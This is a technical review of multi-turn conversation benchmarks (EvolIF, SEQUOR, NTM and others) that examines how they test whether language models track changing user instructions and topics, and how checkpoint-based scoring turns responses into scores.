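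Current models should be able to handle two changes to a dinner booking. When prompts contained 256 old values, GPT-4o gave a stale answer on 32 of 36, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Frontier models failed when they had to work out the current state from a long chain of events. Given logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 (nine more of its responses hit the output limit). Both models got all 40 right when Guo and colleagues gave them the final state directly. These failures matter for agents that work through long logs, but few users will change their plans that many times.

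### EvolIF

EvolIF, which Jia and colleagues released in November 2025 and published at the ACL conference in 2026, tests state-keeping over much longer conversations than StructFlowBench. A program first decides what the state should be at each turn, and a language model then writes a user message that expresses the change. The correct state is therefore known from the start. The program keeps track of three layers:

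- The topic layer records which subjects have come up. Jia and colleagues took 541 topics from IFEval, an existing set of prompts, and removed the formatting requirements.
- The instruction layer holds the set of conditions that currently apply to each topic.
- The constraint layer contains the individual conditions, in 12 groups such as length, format, opening words and emotional tone.

Conditions in the same group exclude each other. For example, a response can't be in both JSON and HTML, two formats for structured text. A topic can therefore have at most one condition from each group at a time. If *I* is the set of conditions on a topic and *G* is any group, then |*I* ∩ *G*| ≤ 1.

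At every turn the program continues the current topic, starts a new one or returns to an old one. It then adds, changes or removes conditions, and may alter a detail, such as asking for five bullet points instead of three.

In one example, the user asks for a happy song for a proposal to build a school playground, then asks for the response to start with the word "kids". Later the user asks for a restaurant description written for senior readers. When the user returns to the playground and asks for exactly 12 bullet points, the response must also be happy and start with "kids", though the user repeats neither condition. The instruction to write for senior readers applies only to the restaurant description.

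This is a good test for stale and dropped conditions, but it's weaker on the other two errors. Jia and colleagues score only whether a response meets the active conditions, so a playground song written for senior readers would lose no points unless that broke another condition. They also check that each user message contains a concrete clue to its topic, so an ambiguous "it" is unlikely to come up. None of the 12 groups tests whether the response is about the right topic.

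#### The patience rule

EvolIF's simulated user starts with a patience score of 3, and a response fails if it breaks any active condition. If *P*(*t*) is the patience after turn *t*:

- after a failure, *P*(*t*) = *P*(*t* − 1) − 1
- after a success, *P*(*t*) = 3

The conversation ends when patience reaches zero, which takes three failures in a row. A model that fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three times finishes after six turns. (The version of November 2025 printed the two cases the wrong way round, but its text and the ACL version agree on this rule.)

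Jia and colleagues ran ten models on 150 dialogues and reported eight measures. These are the results for the two best models and the one with the lowest robustness:

| Measure | How it works | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral-Large-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints met | Average share of active conditions met per turn | 88.57% | 86.22% | 68.34% |
| Turns fully correct | Share of all turns that meet every condition | 72.91% | 69.72% | 49.70% |
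| Robustness | Share of fully correct turns in each conversation, averaged over conversations | 66.40% | 60.81% | 38.56% |
| Recovery | Share of failed turns followed by a success, averaged over conversations | 29.09% | 27.50% | 15.79% |
| Length | Average turns before the end | 19.32 | 16.36 | 7.86 |
| Partial credit | Shares of conditions met, added up over a conversation | 17.11 | 14.11 | 5.37 |
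| Successes | Fully correct turns per conversation | 14.09 | 11.41 | 3.91 |
| Longest run | Most fully correct turns in a row | 8.80 | 7.17 | 2.83 |

GPT-5 met 88.57% of conditions but got only 72.91% of turns fully right, because a turn fails if the model misses even one condition. Its robustness (which the ACL version calls stability) is lower still because this measure gives short conversations as much weight as long ones. For example, a model that gets 16 of 20 turns right in one conversation and 2 of 6 in another has 69% of all turns right, but its robustness is only 57%.

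The patience rule also affects these numbers. A conversation that ends because patience runs out always ends with three failures. GPT-5 failed about 5.2 turns per conversation, so if all its conversations ended this way, more than half of its failures were the final three. The rule affects recovery scores even more, since a model that gets 30 turns right and then fails three in a row scores zero. Jia and colleagues describe poor recovery as a universal weakness, but the low scores are partly due to their stopping rule.

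A model may also keep track of every condition that applies and still be unable to meet them all. One group of conditions in EvolIF requires keywords to appear an exact number of times. GPT-5 met this requirement 90.67% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 80.60% and MiniMax-M2 66.92%, while none of the other seven models reached 30%. The same three models have the highest robustness scores. A condition can stay active for many turns, and breaking it fails the whole turn, so a model that can't count keywords may exhaust the simulated user's patience however well it tracks the conversation. To separate the two abilities, researchers could give the model each final set of conditions in a single message, much as Guo and colleagues did with their logs.

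Many conversations ended around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that models were starting to lose track of interleaved topics and instructions. They may be right, but the numbers of turns, topics and conditions tend to grow together in EvolIF, so the benchmark can't show which of them caused the failures. The patience rule also means that no conversation can end before turn 3, so weak models were bound to start dropping out around then.

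### Separating a topic shift from added length

A change of subject adds turns, so a model that fails afterward may be failing because the conversation is longer, not because the subject changed. A clean test would compare two conversations with the same length, conditions and final request, only one of which leaves the subject in its middle turns. None of the three studies below, on context switching, mixed topics and evolving conditions, makes this comparison, although each isolates something useful.

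Conversation length alone doesn't seem to have a consistent effect. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes a test of three models on yes/no questions in conversations of different lengths, in which the effects varied by model.

#### Noticing that the subject has changed

In *Beyond Continuity*, a Netflix study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Sinha, Steck and colleagues joined the openings of unrelated conversations from the same dataset. They call the first user message after the join a pivot and every other message a refinement. They used two datasets: TopiOCQA, which contains factual questions and answers, and MSC, which contains personal chats. After each message, a model had to answer briefly, say whether the message was a pivot, and list the earlier messages relevant to it.

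The pivot F1 score combines the share of pivots the model found with the share of its pivot labels that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model listed any earlier message as relevant. Five of the ten models give a good idea of the range:

| Model | Pivot F1, TopiOCQA | Over-carry, TopiOCQA | Pivot F1, MSC | Over-carry, MSC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
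| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |

Noticing a topic shift and setting aside the old topic are different abilities. GPT-4o-mini had the best pivot F1 on MSC, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every pivot. Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" raised Llama's pivot F1 on MSC from 0.548 to 0.774, but its over-carry fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%.

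These results show little about how users would be affected. Sinha and colleagues did not score the answers, and a model can list an old message as relevant without its response getting worse. Their conversations also never return to an earlier topic. More importantly, setting aside everything from the first part is correct here only because the two parts come from unrelated conversations. When real users change the subject, facts about them still apply. In MultiChallenge's dessert example, the nut allergy comes up in a conversation about restaurants and has to carry over to the recipes, so a model with a perfect over-carry score could fail that item.

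In another version, Sinha and colleagues placed a single pivot anywhere from turn 2 to turn 20. Most models had lower pivot F1 scores when the pivot came later, and the decline was more gradual for reasoning models. This suggests that shifts are harder to notice after a long conversation on one subject. The results don't show how much a shift itself lowers performance, because there is no equally long conversation without a shift for comparison.

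Some of the decline may also come from how the F1 score is calculated. When the pivot comes later, there are more turns before it that a model can mistake for a pivot. Suppose a model finds 90% of pivots and wrongly labels 2% of other turns as pivots, no matter how long the conversation has run. Leaving aside the turns after the pivot, its F1 would be 0.95 with the pivot at turn 2 and 0.80 with the pivot at turn 20, even though its ability hasn't changed. This can't be the full explanation, since Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4o also found a smaller share of the late pivots.

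#### Mixed topics and changed bookings

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, compared single messages with conversations on three tasks. In the first, the user sets a limit of five sentences and later asks a question that invites a long answer. In the second, the model has to choose the right tool, such as weather or stocks, for the last request in a conversation that mixes several. The third asks for the final date, time and number of people in a restaurant booking. Accuracy in percent changed as follows from the single message to the conversation:

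| Model | Five-sentence limit | Tool selection | Restaurant booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |

These drops have several causes, since the conversations are longer than the single messages and also contain other topics or distractions. Myung argues that length is not the main cause of failures on the five-sentence limit, partly because accuracy peaked at 96% with ten turns. But in the detailed results, that figure is for tool selection. On the five-sentence limit, accuracy averaged 35% across conversations of five to seven turns and 23% across those of eight, nine and eleven, so length may well have mattered. It's also doubtful that this task involves topic shifts. Myung describes the turns in between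 as unrelated, but they were generated with a prompt for a conversation about a single topic.

The tool selection results come closer to separating the two effects. Accuracy showed no clear trend between 6 and 15 turns, but it fell from 98% in conversations with two tools to 64% with five, and was 71% with six. Myung chose the number of tools at random, so the conversations with five tools were presumably not much longer than those with two. This suggests that having more topics makes choosing the right tool harder. Every conversation had at least two topics, though, so there is no single-topic baseline.

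The booking task resembles the dinner example. Models got all three details right in 85% of cases where the user changed their mind, 86% where the user added small talk, and 91% where the user mentioned other people's bookings. Small talk seems to have lowered accuracy about as much as a revised booking, although some conversations may have contained both. In one of Myung's examples, a user books a table for three at 7 pm, mentions that a friend has booked for 6 pm, and then changes the party to four. The right answer is four people at 7 pm, but the paper lists 6 pm as the correct time and 7 pm as the model's mistake. That may be a slip in the table, but if the dataset has the same error, some correct answers were marked wrong.

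#### Fifty turns with changing conditions

All conversations in SEQUOR have 50 turns, which makes it easier to separate changes in the user's conditions from length. The researchers collected 1,446 conditions from real chats, such as answering without pronouns, and wrote 200 sequences of everyday questions. They used the same sequences with different schedules of conditions, for 1,400 conversations in total. The average drops in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, across 11 models, were:

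- one condition from the start: 26%
- three conditions from the start: 38%
- one condition at the start, then another every five or ten turns until there are three: 63%
- a random mixture of additions and replacements: 27%

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had smaller drops, from 9% with the random mixture to 40% when conditions accumulated.

The 63% figure looks dramatic, but it compares a turn with one condition to a turn with three, and a response must meet all of them to count. It's fairer to compare the two schedules with three conditions once all three are active. When the conditions arrived every five turns, accuracy was lower from turn 11 onward than when the user gave all three at the start. With ten-turn gaps, the same happened from turn 21. At these points, the number of turns and the number of conditions are the same, so the way the conditions arrived probably made the difference.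 (This is related to the gradual disclosure of a task, which *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* examines.)

In another schedule, a new condition replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. Models can therefore follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they struggle to keep following it as more turns go by. After a replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. Perhaps the old condition was competing with the new one, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, but the length of the conversation by then could also be responsible.

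Some models may have declined with a single condition simply because the condition was no longer in their input. When a conversation grew longer than a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, which could include the only statement of the condition. This truncation can't explain the 27% drop with the random mixture, where every active condition appeared within the previous 15 turns.

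*SEQUOR* does not test topic shifts separately. Its conditions apply to every question, so a model never has to work out which topic a condition belongs to. In the dinner example, *SEQUOR* could detect that a model used the old time or left out the vegetarian food, but not that it asked the restaurant about a lift.

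## How the Non-linear Task Multi-turn Dialogue benchmark works and what it found

Each request in EvolIF concerns only one topic, while every NTM conversation ends with a task that draws on several parts of the conversation. Hu and colleagues published the benchmark in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026.

### How the conversations are made

The benchmark has 405 conversations, with target lengths of 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns. The targets are approximate, since the longest conversation has 27 turns. The conversations cover two domains, planning for daily life (such as trips) and coding support.

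Hu and colleagues had language models draft the conversations from a few examples. Human annotators then edited the drafts and filtered them by three criteria:

- Coherence and naturalness. Topic shifts must be plausible rather than random, and the conversation should contain the clarifications and digressions of a human one.
- Task complexity. The final task must require the model to combine information from several turns, including the user's changes of mind. Looking up a single fact is not enough.
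- Clear and objective checkpoints. It must be possible to split the final request into unambiguous checkpoints, at least three per task.

The second criterion should make NTM a test of long-range dependency, but it's an instruction to annotators and sets no minimum distance, so a task could combine information from several turns that all come near the end. For Hy-MultiTurn, by contrast, Ye and colleagues deliberately varied the distance between the key information and the final message.

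None of the three criteria requires models to fail on a conversation, so comparing scores on short and long conversations would be more informative for NTM than it was for MultiChallenge.

Ending a conversation with a task makes grading easier. Midway through, many replies are acceptable, and it's often unclear which earlier facts a reply should reflect. A travel plan or a finished program should reflect all the facts that still apply, so a grader can check them one by one. Like MultiChallenge's dessert request, the task also doesn't have to reveal which facts matter.

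The drawback is that one response has to represent the whole conversation. If a model gives an outdated value in turn 12 and the user corrects it in turn 13, the final answer may be perfect even though the user had to step in.

### The family trip

The main example is the 15-turn family trip mentioned earlier. In the first turn, the user mentions several possible destinations, and the next turns cover an itinerary for Hokkaido, in northern Japan, with attractions for children. In turn 4, the user decides Hokkaido is too cold and switches to Thailand, considering Phuket and Chiang Mai. They ask for two different Phuket itineraries in turn 5. In turn 7, they start worrying about the safety of international flights, and the conversation turns to aircraft types and comfort.

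The user returns to Phuket in turn 9, now wanting a more relaxing trip without snorkelling. In turn 10, they ask about staying at a beach resort in Chiang Mai. Chiang Mai is hundreds of kilometres from the sea, so either Hu and colleagues describe this turn inaccurately or the assistant should have objected. The seafood allergy comes up in turn 14. In turn 15, the user chooses Phuket, changes their mind about snorkelling and asks for a travel memorandum with an overview of the destination, a budget, recommended experiences, local food and visa information.

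By then, much of what the user has said no longer applies:

| Information | Turn | Status when the model writes the memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family trip with children | 1–3 | Current |
| Hokkaido | 1–3 | Replaced in turn 4 |
| Thailand | 4 | Current |
| Worry about flying | 7 | Never withdrawn, but not needed |
| More relaxing trip | 9 | Probably current |
| No snorkelling | 9 | Replaced in turn 15 |
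| Beach resort in Chiang Mai | 10 | Replaced in turn 15 |
| Seafood allergy | 14 | Current |
| Phuket, with snorkelling reconsidered | 15 | Current |

("Probably", because a user who reconsiders snorkelling may also want a livelier trip.)

This is a good test of whether a model relies on outdated information. A model that misses the user's revisions could put Chiang Mai in the memorandum or tell the family to avoid snorkelling. It's a weaker test of long-range memory, because the final message contains both the choice of Phuket and the change of mind about snorkelling, and the allergy appears one turn earlier. The only older details the model clearly needs are the children, the user's wish for a relaxing trip, and the contents of the Phuket itineraries, and the assistant may have repeated some of these later. On snorkelling, turn 9 can only mislead the model, so deleting it would make that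 part of the task easier.

The coding example has a similar weakness. The user asks for a basic calculator in Python, then for error handling and for integers instead of decimals, with digressions about good practice for handling errors and writing comments. At the end, the user "consolidates all refinements into a final request for the complete code". If this means the last message lists the requirements again, a model could write the program without seeing the rest of the conversation. Even if it doesn't, one of the last few replies may already contain code with most of the changes.

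### Three ways to supply the history

Hu and colleagues ran four models on NTM and supplied the conversation history in three ways: in full, truncated to the last four turns, and through Context-Agent, their own tree-based method.

Context-Agent keeps one tree for each topic, with branches for separate lines of discussion, such as Phuket and Chiang Mai. When a new message arrives, a small model, Gemma 3 12B, decides whether it continues the current topic, returns to an old one or starts a new one. The system then searches that topic for the earlier turn most similar to the message. If that turn suggests the message belongs elsewhere, the small model decides whether to switch to another branch or open a new one. The main model then receives the full current branch and one-sentence summaries of the turns outside it.

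When the user returns to Phuket in turn 9, the main model should therefore receive the earlier discussion of Phuket in full, and Hokkaido and flight safety only in summary. Hu and colleagues say the first three turns are of little use for the discussion of Thailand. This is true of the sights in Hokkaido, but those turns also show that the trip has to suit children. If the summaries leave this out, the main model may never receive it.

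### The pass rates

The table shows each model's checkpoint pass rate, the average share of checkpoints passed, which Hu and colleagues call the Task Completion Rate. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the full history:

| Model | Full history | Last four turns | Change | Context-Agent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 55.2% | −30.8 | 88.9% | +2.9 |
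| GLM-4-Plus | 71.5% | 45.1% | −26.4 | 77.3% | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.1% | 44.0% | −21.1 | 71.4% | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.3% | 42.8% | −21.5 | 69.3% | +5.0 |

Hu and colleagues report relative changes instead, which are larger. GPT-4.1's gain of 2.9 points, from a baseline of 86.0, is a 3.4% increase, and Llama's gain of 6.3 points is a 9.7% increase. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who reads 9.7% as 9.7 percentage points would overestimate Llama's improvement by about half.

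The gains are also small enough for noise to matter, and the tables have no confidence intervals. GPT-4.1's gain of 2.9 points, for example, might be mostly chance. If each of the 405 tasks has three checkpoints, the minimum, there are 1,215 in total. The 95% margin of error on the difference between GPT-4.1's two pass rates would then be about 2.6 points if the checkpoints were independent, and about 4.6 if all the checkpoints in a conversation passed or failed together. These rough figures treat the two runs as separate samples. A paired analysis, which compares results on the same conversation, would probably give a smaller margin.

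The other three gains are more certain, though the margin for those models is between 3.5 and 6.5 points. All four changes go in the same direction, which adds some support. On Hy-MultiTurn, which has about half as many conversations but three runs per model, Ye and colleagues found that a 2.6-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

Context-Agent's reduction in context is much clearer than its gains in accuracy. It cut the average context by 45.5% to 52.3%, depending on the model, and by at least 40% at every conversation length. The main model gets less text, but the smaller models do extra work that presumably isn't included in the token count. In 20-turn conversations, the average response took 13.5 seconds with Context-Agent and 12.5 with the full history.

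### What truncation removed

Every model lost about a third of its pass rate when it could see only the last four turns. These losses are far too large to be noise, so a substantial share of NTM's checkpoints depend on earlier turns. This is much better evidence of long-range dependency than the average of 17 turns. Removing history can also fix some answers, as it did for the t-SNE code, so the number of checkpoints that needed the older turns may be higher than these net losses indicate.

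But GPT-4.1 still passed 55.2% of checkpoints with only the last four turns, nearly two thirds of its full-history rate. That's high for a benchmark meant to test long-range reasoning. Some of these checkpoints may concern things the final message asks for directly, such as a section on visas. Others may depend on facts that came up late or that the assistant repeated, and some may be easy to pass by luck. Hu and colleagues didn't run the models on the final message alone, which would have helped show how many checkpoints can be passed without any earlier turns.

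The truncation results also don't show how far back the missing information was. The oldest deleted turn is nine turns before the final message in a ten-turn conversation and 24 turns before it in a 25-turn conversation. If truncation lowered pass rates more in the longer conversations, that would suggest they depend on more of their early turns. But the main results break down only token use by length and give one overall pass rate for each model and method, so they don't show whether this happened.

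Hu and colleagues say that Context-Agent's improvements are consistent across conversation lengths. In the same passage, they say it beats using the full history "in most cases", although it does so for all four models overall. The exceptions may be at particular lengths. If so, it would be useful to know which ones.

The loss may also combine the effect of missing turns with the effect of worse earlier replies. The token counts differ between models and are averages over all turns, which suggests that each model wrote its own replies throughout the conversation. If so, a truncated model wrote its earlier replies with only recent turns available, and by the final task its last four turns may have contained mistakes that the full-history version did not make. A cleaner removal test would keep the full history up to the final message and delete the early turns only then.

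#### Why GPT-4.1 did better

With the full history, GPT-4.1 scored 14.5 to 21.7 points higher than the other three models. The conversations fit into every model's context window, so Hu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a large window doesn't guarantee effective use of the context.

The truncation results weaken this explanation. When the models had only the last four turns, GPT-4.1 still led by 10.1 to 12.4 points, more than half of its full-history lead over each model. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from general ability, such as writing a complete memorandum or a correct program. The rest may reflect better use of the long history, but a stronger model could also gain more from the same facts because it's better at putting them together. Giving the models all the current facts in one message would help separate these possibilities, but NTM has no such condition.

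### Does the tree matter?

Hu and colleagues also tested Context-Agent with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V3 as the main model. One variant had no trees. It searched the plain history and gave the model the three or five turns most similar to the new message. The other kept the trees but used simple rules instead of a similarity search to choose the branch. These are the results beside those from the main experiment:

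| What DeepSeek-V3 received | Checkpoint pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Context-Agent | 69.3% |
| Full history | 64.3% |
| Context-Agent without the similarity search | 45.3% |
| Last four turns | 42.8% |
| Similarity search without the trees | 41.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential. They report drops of 35.5% without the trees and 29.5% without the search, relative to the full history. However, researchers who remove parts of a system usually compare the results with the complete system. Compared with the complete Context-Agent, the pass rate fell by 27.8 points without the trees and 24.0 points without the search.

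The most surprising result is that similarity search without the trees, which searches the whole conversation for relevant turns, did no better than taking the latest four turns. It scored 1.3 points lower, which is well within the noise. A likely reason is that a message asking for a travel memorandum doesn't much resemble a turn about children's attractions or a slower pace, so a similarity search can easily miss both. Even if the search chose perfectly, three to five turns may be too few for a task that collects facts from the whole conversation.

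This makes the search a weak baseline for Context-Agent, which gives the model an entire branch and a summary of everything else. Removing the trees also removed those summaries, so the 27.8 points don't measure the value of the trees alone. A fairer baseline would have no trees and would give the model the last few turns in full, with one-sentence summaries of all the earlier ones. Tannenbaum's results suggest that this could do well, since answers based on a short summary satisfied users' requests almost as well as answers based on the full history.

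The other variant is some evidence that summaries aren't enough. Its pass rate was only 2.5 points above truncation, even though the model should still have seen summaries of the right branch when the variant picked the wrong one. But the pass rate fell oddly far for a change in how the system chooses branches, and Hu and colleagues describe the variant only briefly, so it may have been missing other parts of the system besides the search.

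In *ArborMem*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this experiment in August. ArborMem also stores a conversation as a set of trees, but it keeps a separate collection of facts that it can search across all of them. They turned off the part that finds the right branch and supplies its contents, but kept the collection of facts. On 50 questions from LongMemEval, an existing benchmark, accuracy fell from 82% to 70% (six questions) with Qwen3-30B as the main model and from 48% to 46% (one question) with Qwen3-4B. Finding the right branch may well help, but the effect looks smaller than NTM's ablation suggests.

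### How far the results carry over

Hu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the method that does best on it. That isn't improper, and NTM's conversations share some features with real ones, but they all move between identifiable topics, which favours a method that sorts turns by topic. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1-70B on an adapted version of TopiOCQA, the public dataset of factual questions described earlier. The model's answers exactly matched the reference 13.3% of the time with the full history, 7.1% with truncation and 16.2% with Context-Agent, which used 57% as many tokens as the full history. This is a useful check on the method, but it covers only one model and doesn't test NTM itself.

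The models tested are a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to know how assistants perform now. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the other three from 2024, so all four were at least a year old when the paper came out. Hu and colleagues also disabled reasoning, the step-by-step working that many newer models do before they answer. On Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues found that reasoning raised the scores of five models by 7.1 to 14.0 points. GPT-4.1 passed 86.0% of NTM's checkpoints without reasoning, so current models may have little room to improve on the benchmark.

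The contexts are also short by current standards. With the full history, they averaged from 3,540 tokens for the shortest conversations to 12,803 for the longest. Because the history grows with every turn, the context for the final task would be nearly twice the average, or perhaps 25,000 tokens in GPT-4.1's longest conversations. GPT-4.1 can take in a million. (DeepSeek-V3 and Llama have exactly the same average of 3,540 tokens for ten-turn conversations, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

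Results from much longer sessions suggest that simple recall is no longer hard for good systems. *CTXAgent* (October 2026), a paper on AI agents that manage their own context, describes sessions of 101 to 115 turns in which every set-up answered all the memory questions correctly and followed all the standing rules. NTM's final tasks are probably harder than direct memory questions because the model has to work out which facts matter. Current models can also still fail in shorter conversations. GPT-5.5, the best model on Hy-MultiTurn, averaged 77.2% on a measure that gives partial credit for each requirement met.

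Other researchers don't seem to have taken up NTM much so far. Neither Hy-MultiTurn nor *ArborMem*, two later papers on closely related problems, cites it. Lv and colleagues instead built their own benchmark of interleaved topics, BranchMemEval, with 100 questions in 33 conversations of 42 to 52 turns. In their motivating example, Sam is revising a paper and planning a conference trip. The latest turns are about the trip, but a vague follow-up refers to the paper, so the model has to work out which topic the user has returned to.

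On BranchMemEval, word-matching search scored 73%, the full history 66% and the most recent turns 59%. On NTM, by contrast, plain search scored far below the full history. With 100 questions, BranchMemEval's seven-point gap could be chance, but a true gap like NTM's, 22.8 points in favor of the full history, is very unlikely. The results probably differ because most BranchMemEval questions ask for specific items from one thread, which a search can find, while an NTM task needs many facts at once. The "most recent turns" condition allowed about 32,000 tokens, enough to hold most of the conversations in full, so its 59% can't be compared with NTM's results for the last four turns.

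## How checkpoint scoring turns a response into a number

GPT-4.1's score of 86.0% on NTM summarises at least 1,215 yes/no decisions. The researchers first had to decide what counted as a correct answer to each task and which questions to ask about it. They also had to choose a rule for combining the decisions. Other reasonable choices could have given the same responses a very different score.

### From a conversation to a list of questions

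The first step is to write down the correct final state of the conversation, ideally before looking at any responses. In NTM's family trip example, this means Phuket with snorkelling, child-friendly activities, food safe for someone with a seafood allergy, and all five parts of the memorandum, including the budget and visa information. The list below leaves out the wish for a more relaxing trip because it may no longer apply, and a checkpoint on it could fail a sensible answer.

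Longer conversations need a record of every change. In one task by Ye and colleagues, a user sets prices for a software product over 38 turns. The basic plan's monthly fee goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, and the user also considers and rejects two other pricing schemes. The researchers recorded each revision and rejection, so they could trace the final value to a particular turn.

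The next step is to split the task into yes/no questions. Hu and colleagues told their annotators that each checkpoint should correspond to a specific sub-goal of the user's final request. A designer who took this literally would write "Does the memorandum suggest local food?" and could miss the allergy. The designer can use the final request to decide what to ask about, but needs the final state to know what counts as right.

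Each question must be worded so that a grader can answer it from the response. "Does the memorandum take the allergy into account?" is a poor checkpoint, because a response could warn about seafood and later recommend prawn soup. "Is every recommended dish free of fish and shellfish?" is better. Thai cooking uses a lot of fish sauce and shrimp paste, though, so the question should also specify whether those count.

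*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes such lists automatically, sets out four rules for a good criterion. It should have an explicit pass condition, contain all the information needed to judge it, test only one requirement, and not refer to other criteria. The second rule matters a lot in this system because the judge model sees the response and a single criterion but not the original task, so it couldn't decide whether a dish "respects the user's allergy" unless the criterion named the allergy. *RubricArmor* (2026), on a similar system, adds that criteria should allow alternative correct solutions. For example, a checkpoint that required massaman curry would fail a memorandum that suggested other, equally good dishes.

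Suppose a model writes a memorandum for a week in Phuket, with all five parts, a snorkelling trip and a visit to an aquarium. The food section starts with a reminder about the allergy, then recommends mango sticky rice, banana roti and tom yum goong, which is a prawn soup. The five checkpoints here are illustrative and are not NTM's own:

| Checkpoint | What the response contains | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
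| Is the plan for Phuket and no other destination? | Seven days in Phuket | Yes |
| Do the recommended experiences include snorkelling? | A snorkelling trip | Yes |
| Is at least one activity suitable for young children? | The aquarium | Yes |
| Is every recommended dish free of fish and shellfish, including sauces and pastes? | Prawn soup | No |
| Are all five requested parts present? | All five | Yes |

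The response passes four of five checkpoints, or 80%.

This score depends on how finely the designer splits the task. The last checkpoint combines five requirements, which breaks the rule about testing one thing at a time. If the designer replaces it with five separate questions, the same response passes eight of nine, or 89%. The prawn soup is just as dangerous, but it now lowers the score by about 11 percentage points instead of 20.

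### Averaging over tasks or over checkpoints

A benchmark has many tasks, and there are two common ways to average over them. If there are *N* tasks, and a model passes *k*ᵢ of the *n*ᵢ checkpoints in task *i*, its pass rate is:

- averaged per task: (1/*N*) × Σ (*k*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)
- pooled over checkpoints: Σ *k*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

If a model passes 3 of 3 checkpoints in one task and 5 of 10 in another, the per-task average is (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. The pooled rate is 8/13, or 61.5%. The per-task average weights all tasks equally, while pooling weights each task by its number of checkpoints, so the task with ten counts more than three times as much as the task with three.

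The pooled version goes back to *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark that split instructions into yes/no questions. It has 500 single-turn instructions and 2,250 questions, and its main measure is the share of all questions that get a "yes". Graders have to be strict. If the user asks for one-sentence hotel reviews and one review has two sentences, the answer is "no".

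Pooling has a large effect on InFoBench. The benchmark combines an easy set of 252 instructions, with an average of 2.7 questions each, and a hard set of 248 instructions, with an average of 6.3. The hard set contains about half of the instructions but 69% of the questions, so it dominates the overall score. A designer may want this weighting, but pooling produces it automatically and it is easy to overlook. When Qin and colleagues compared their measure with ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, they calculated their measure separately for each instruction.

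Hu and colleagues' definition of NTM's pass rate doesn't make clear how they combined results across tasks. The method would matter little if most tasks had similar numbers of checkpoints, but they report only that each task has at least three.

### How many responses are fully correct

The memorandum with the prawn soup is 80% correct, but that is little help to the user who receives it. Strict accuracy is the share of responses that pass every checkpoint, so this response counts as zero.

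It isn't possible to work out strict accuracy from a pass rate alone. Take a model that passes 86% of checkpoints, with five in every task. If each checkpoint has the same 86% chance of passing and the passes are independent, the share of fully correct responses is 0.86⁵, or 47%. But failures may also be spread out or bunched together:

- The model misses 0.7 checkpoints per response on average. If no response misses more than one, 70% of responses contain a mistake and only 30% are fully correct.
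- If every response that fails one checkpoint fails all five, 14% of responses are completely wrong and 86% are fully correct.

For a pass rate *p* and *n* checkpoints per task, independence gives *p*ⁿ. The lowest possible strict accuracy is 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, and the highest is *p*. At a pass rate of 86%, this gives:

| Checkpoints per task | Lowest possible | Independent | Highest possible |
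| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 58% | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 22% | 86% |

GPT-4.1's result on NTM could therefore mean that most of its final answers were fully usable or that most contained an error. The real share of fully usable answers is probably higher than the estimate that treats errors as independent, because tasks differ in difficulty and a model that loses track of a conversation tends to make several errors in the same answer. Results from Hy-MultiTurn, described below, support this.

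### Weights and gates

Neither the pass rate nor strict accuracy separates a dangerous mistake from a trivial one. One solution is to give each checkpoint a weight and report the share of the total weight that the response earns. Tkachenko and colleagues use weights of 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones. A stronger measure is a gate, a checkpoint whose failure sets the whole task's score to zero. Here is how five rules would score the Phuket memorandum:

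| Scoring rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 80% |
| Weight 5 for destination and allergy, 3 for snorkelling and children, 1 for the five parts | 71% |
| Half the credit for checkpoints passed, half for a perfect response | 40% |
| Equal weights, with the allergy as a gate | 0% |
| Strict accuracy | 0% |

The rule that gives 40% comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks in software rather than just answering questions. Agent tasks can have many stages, so researchers often want to give credit for milestones without scoring an unfinished job nearly as high as a finished one. Many agent benchmarks do this by reporting two numbers. *CAP* (2026), on browser agents, uses critical items as gates, averages the rest, and reports the result beside the share of perfect responses. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), whose checkpoints each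 contain several steps, describes four scores for the same decisions, and the strictest requires every step to be correct.

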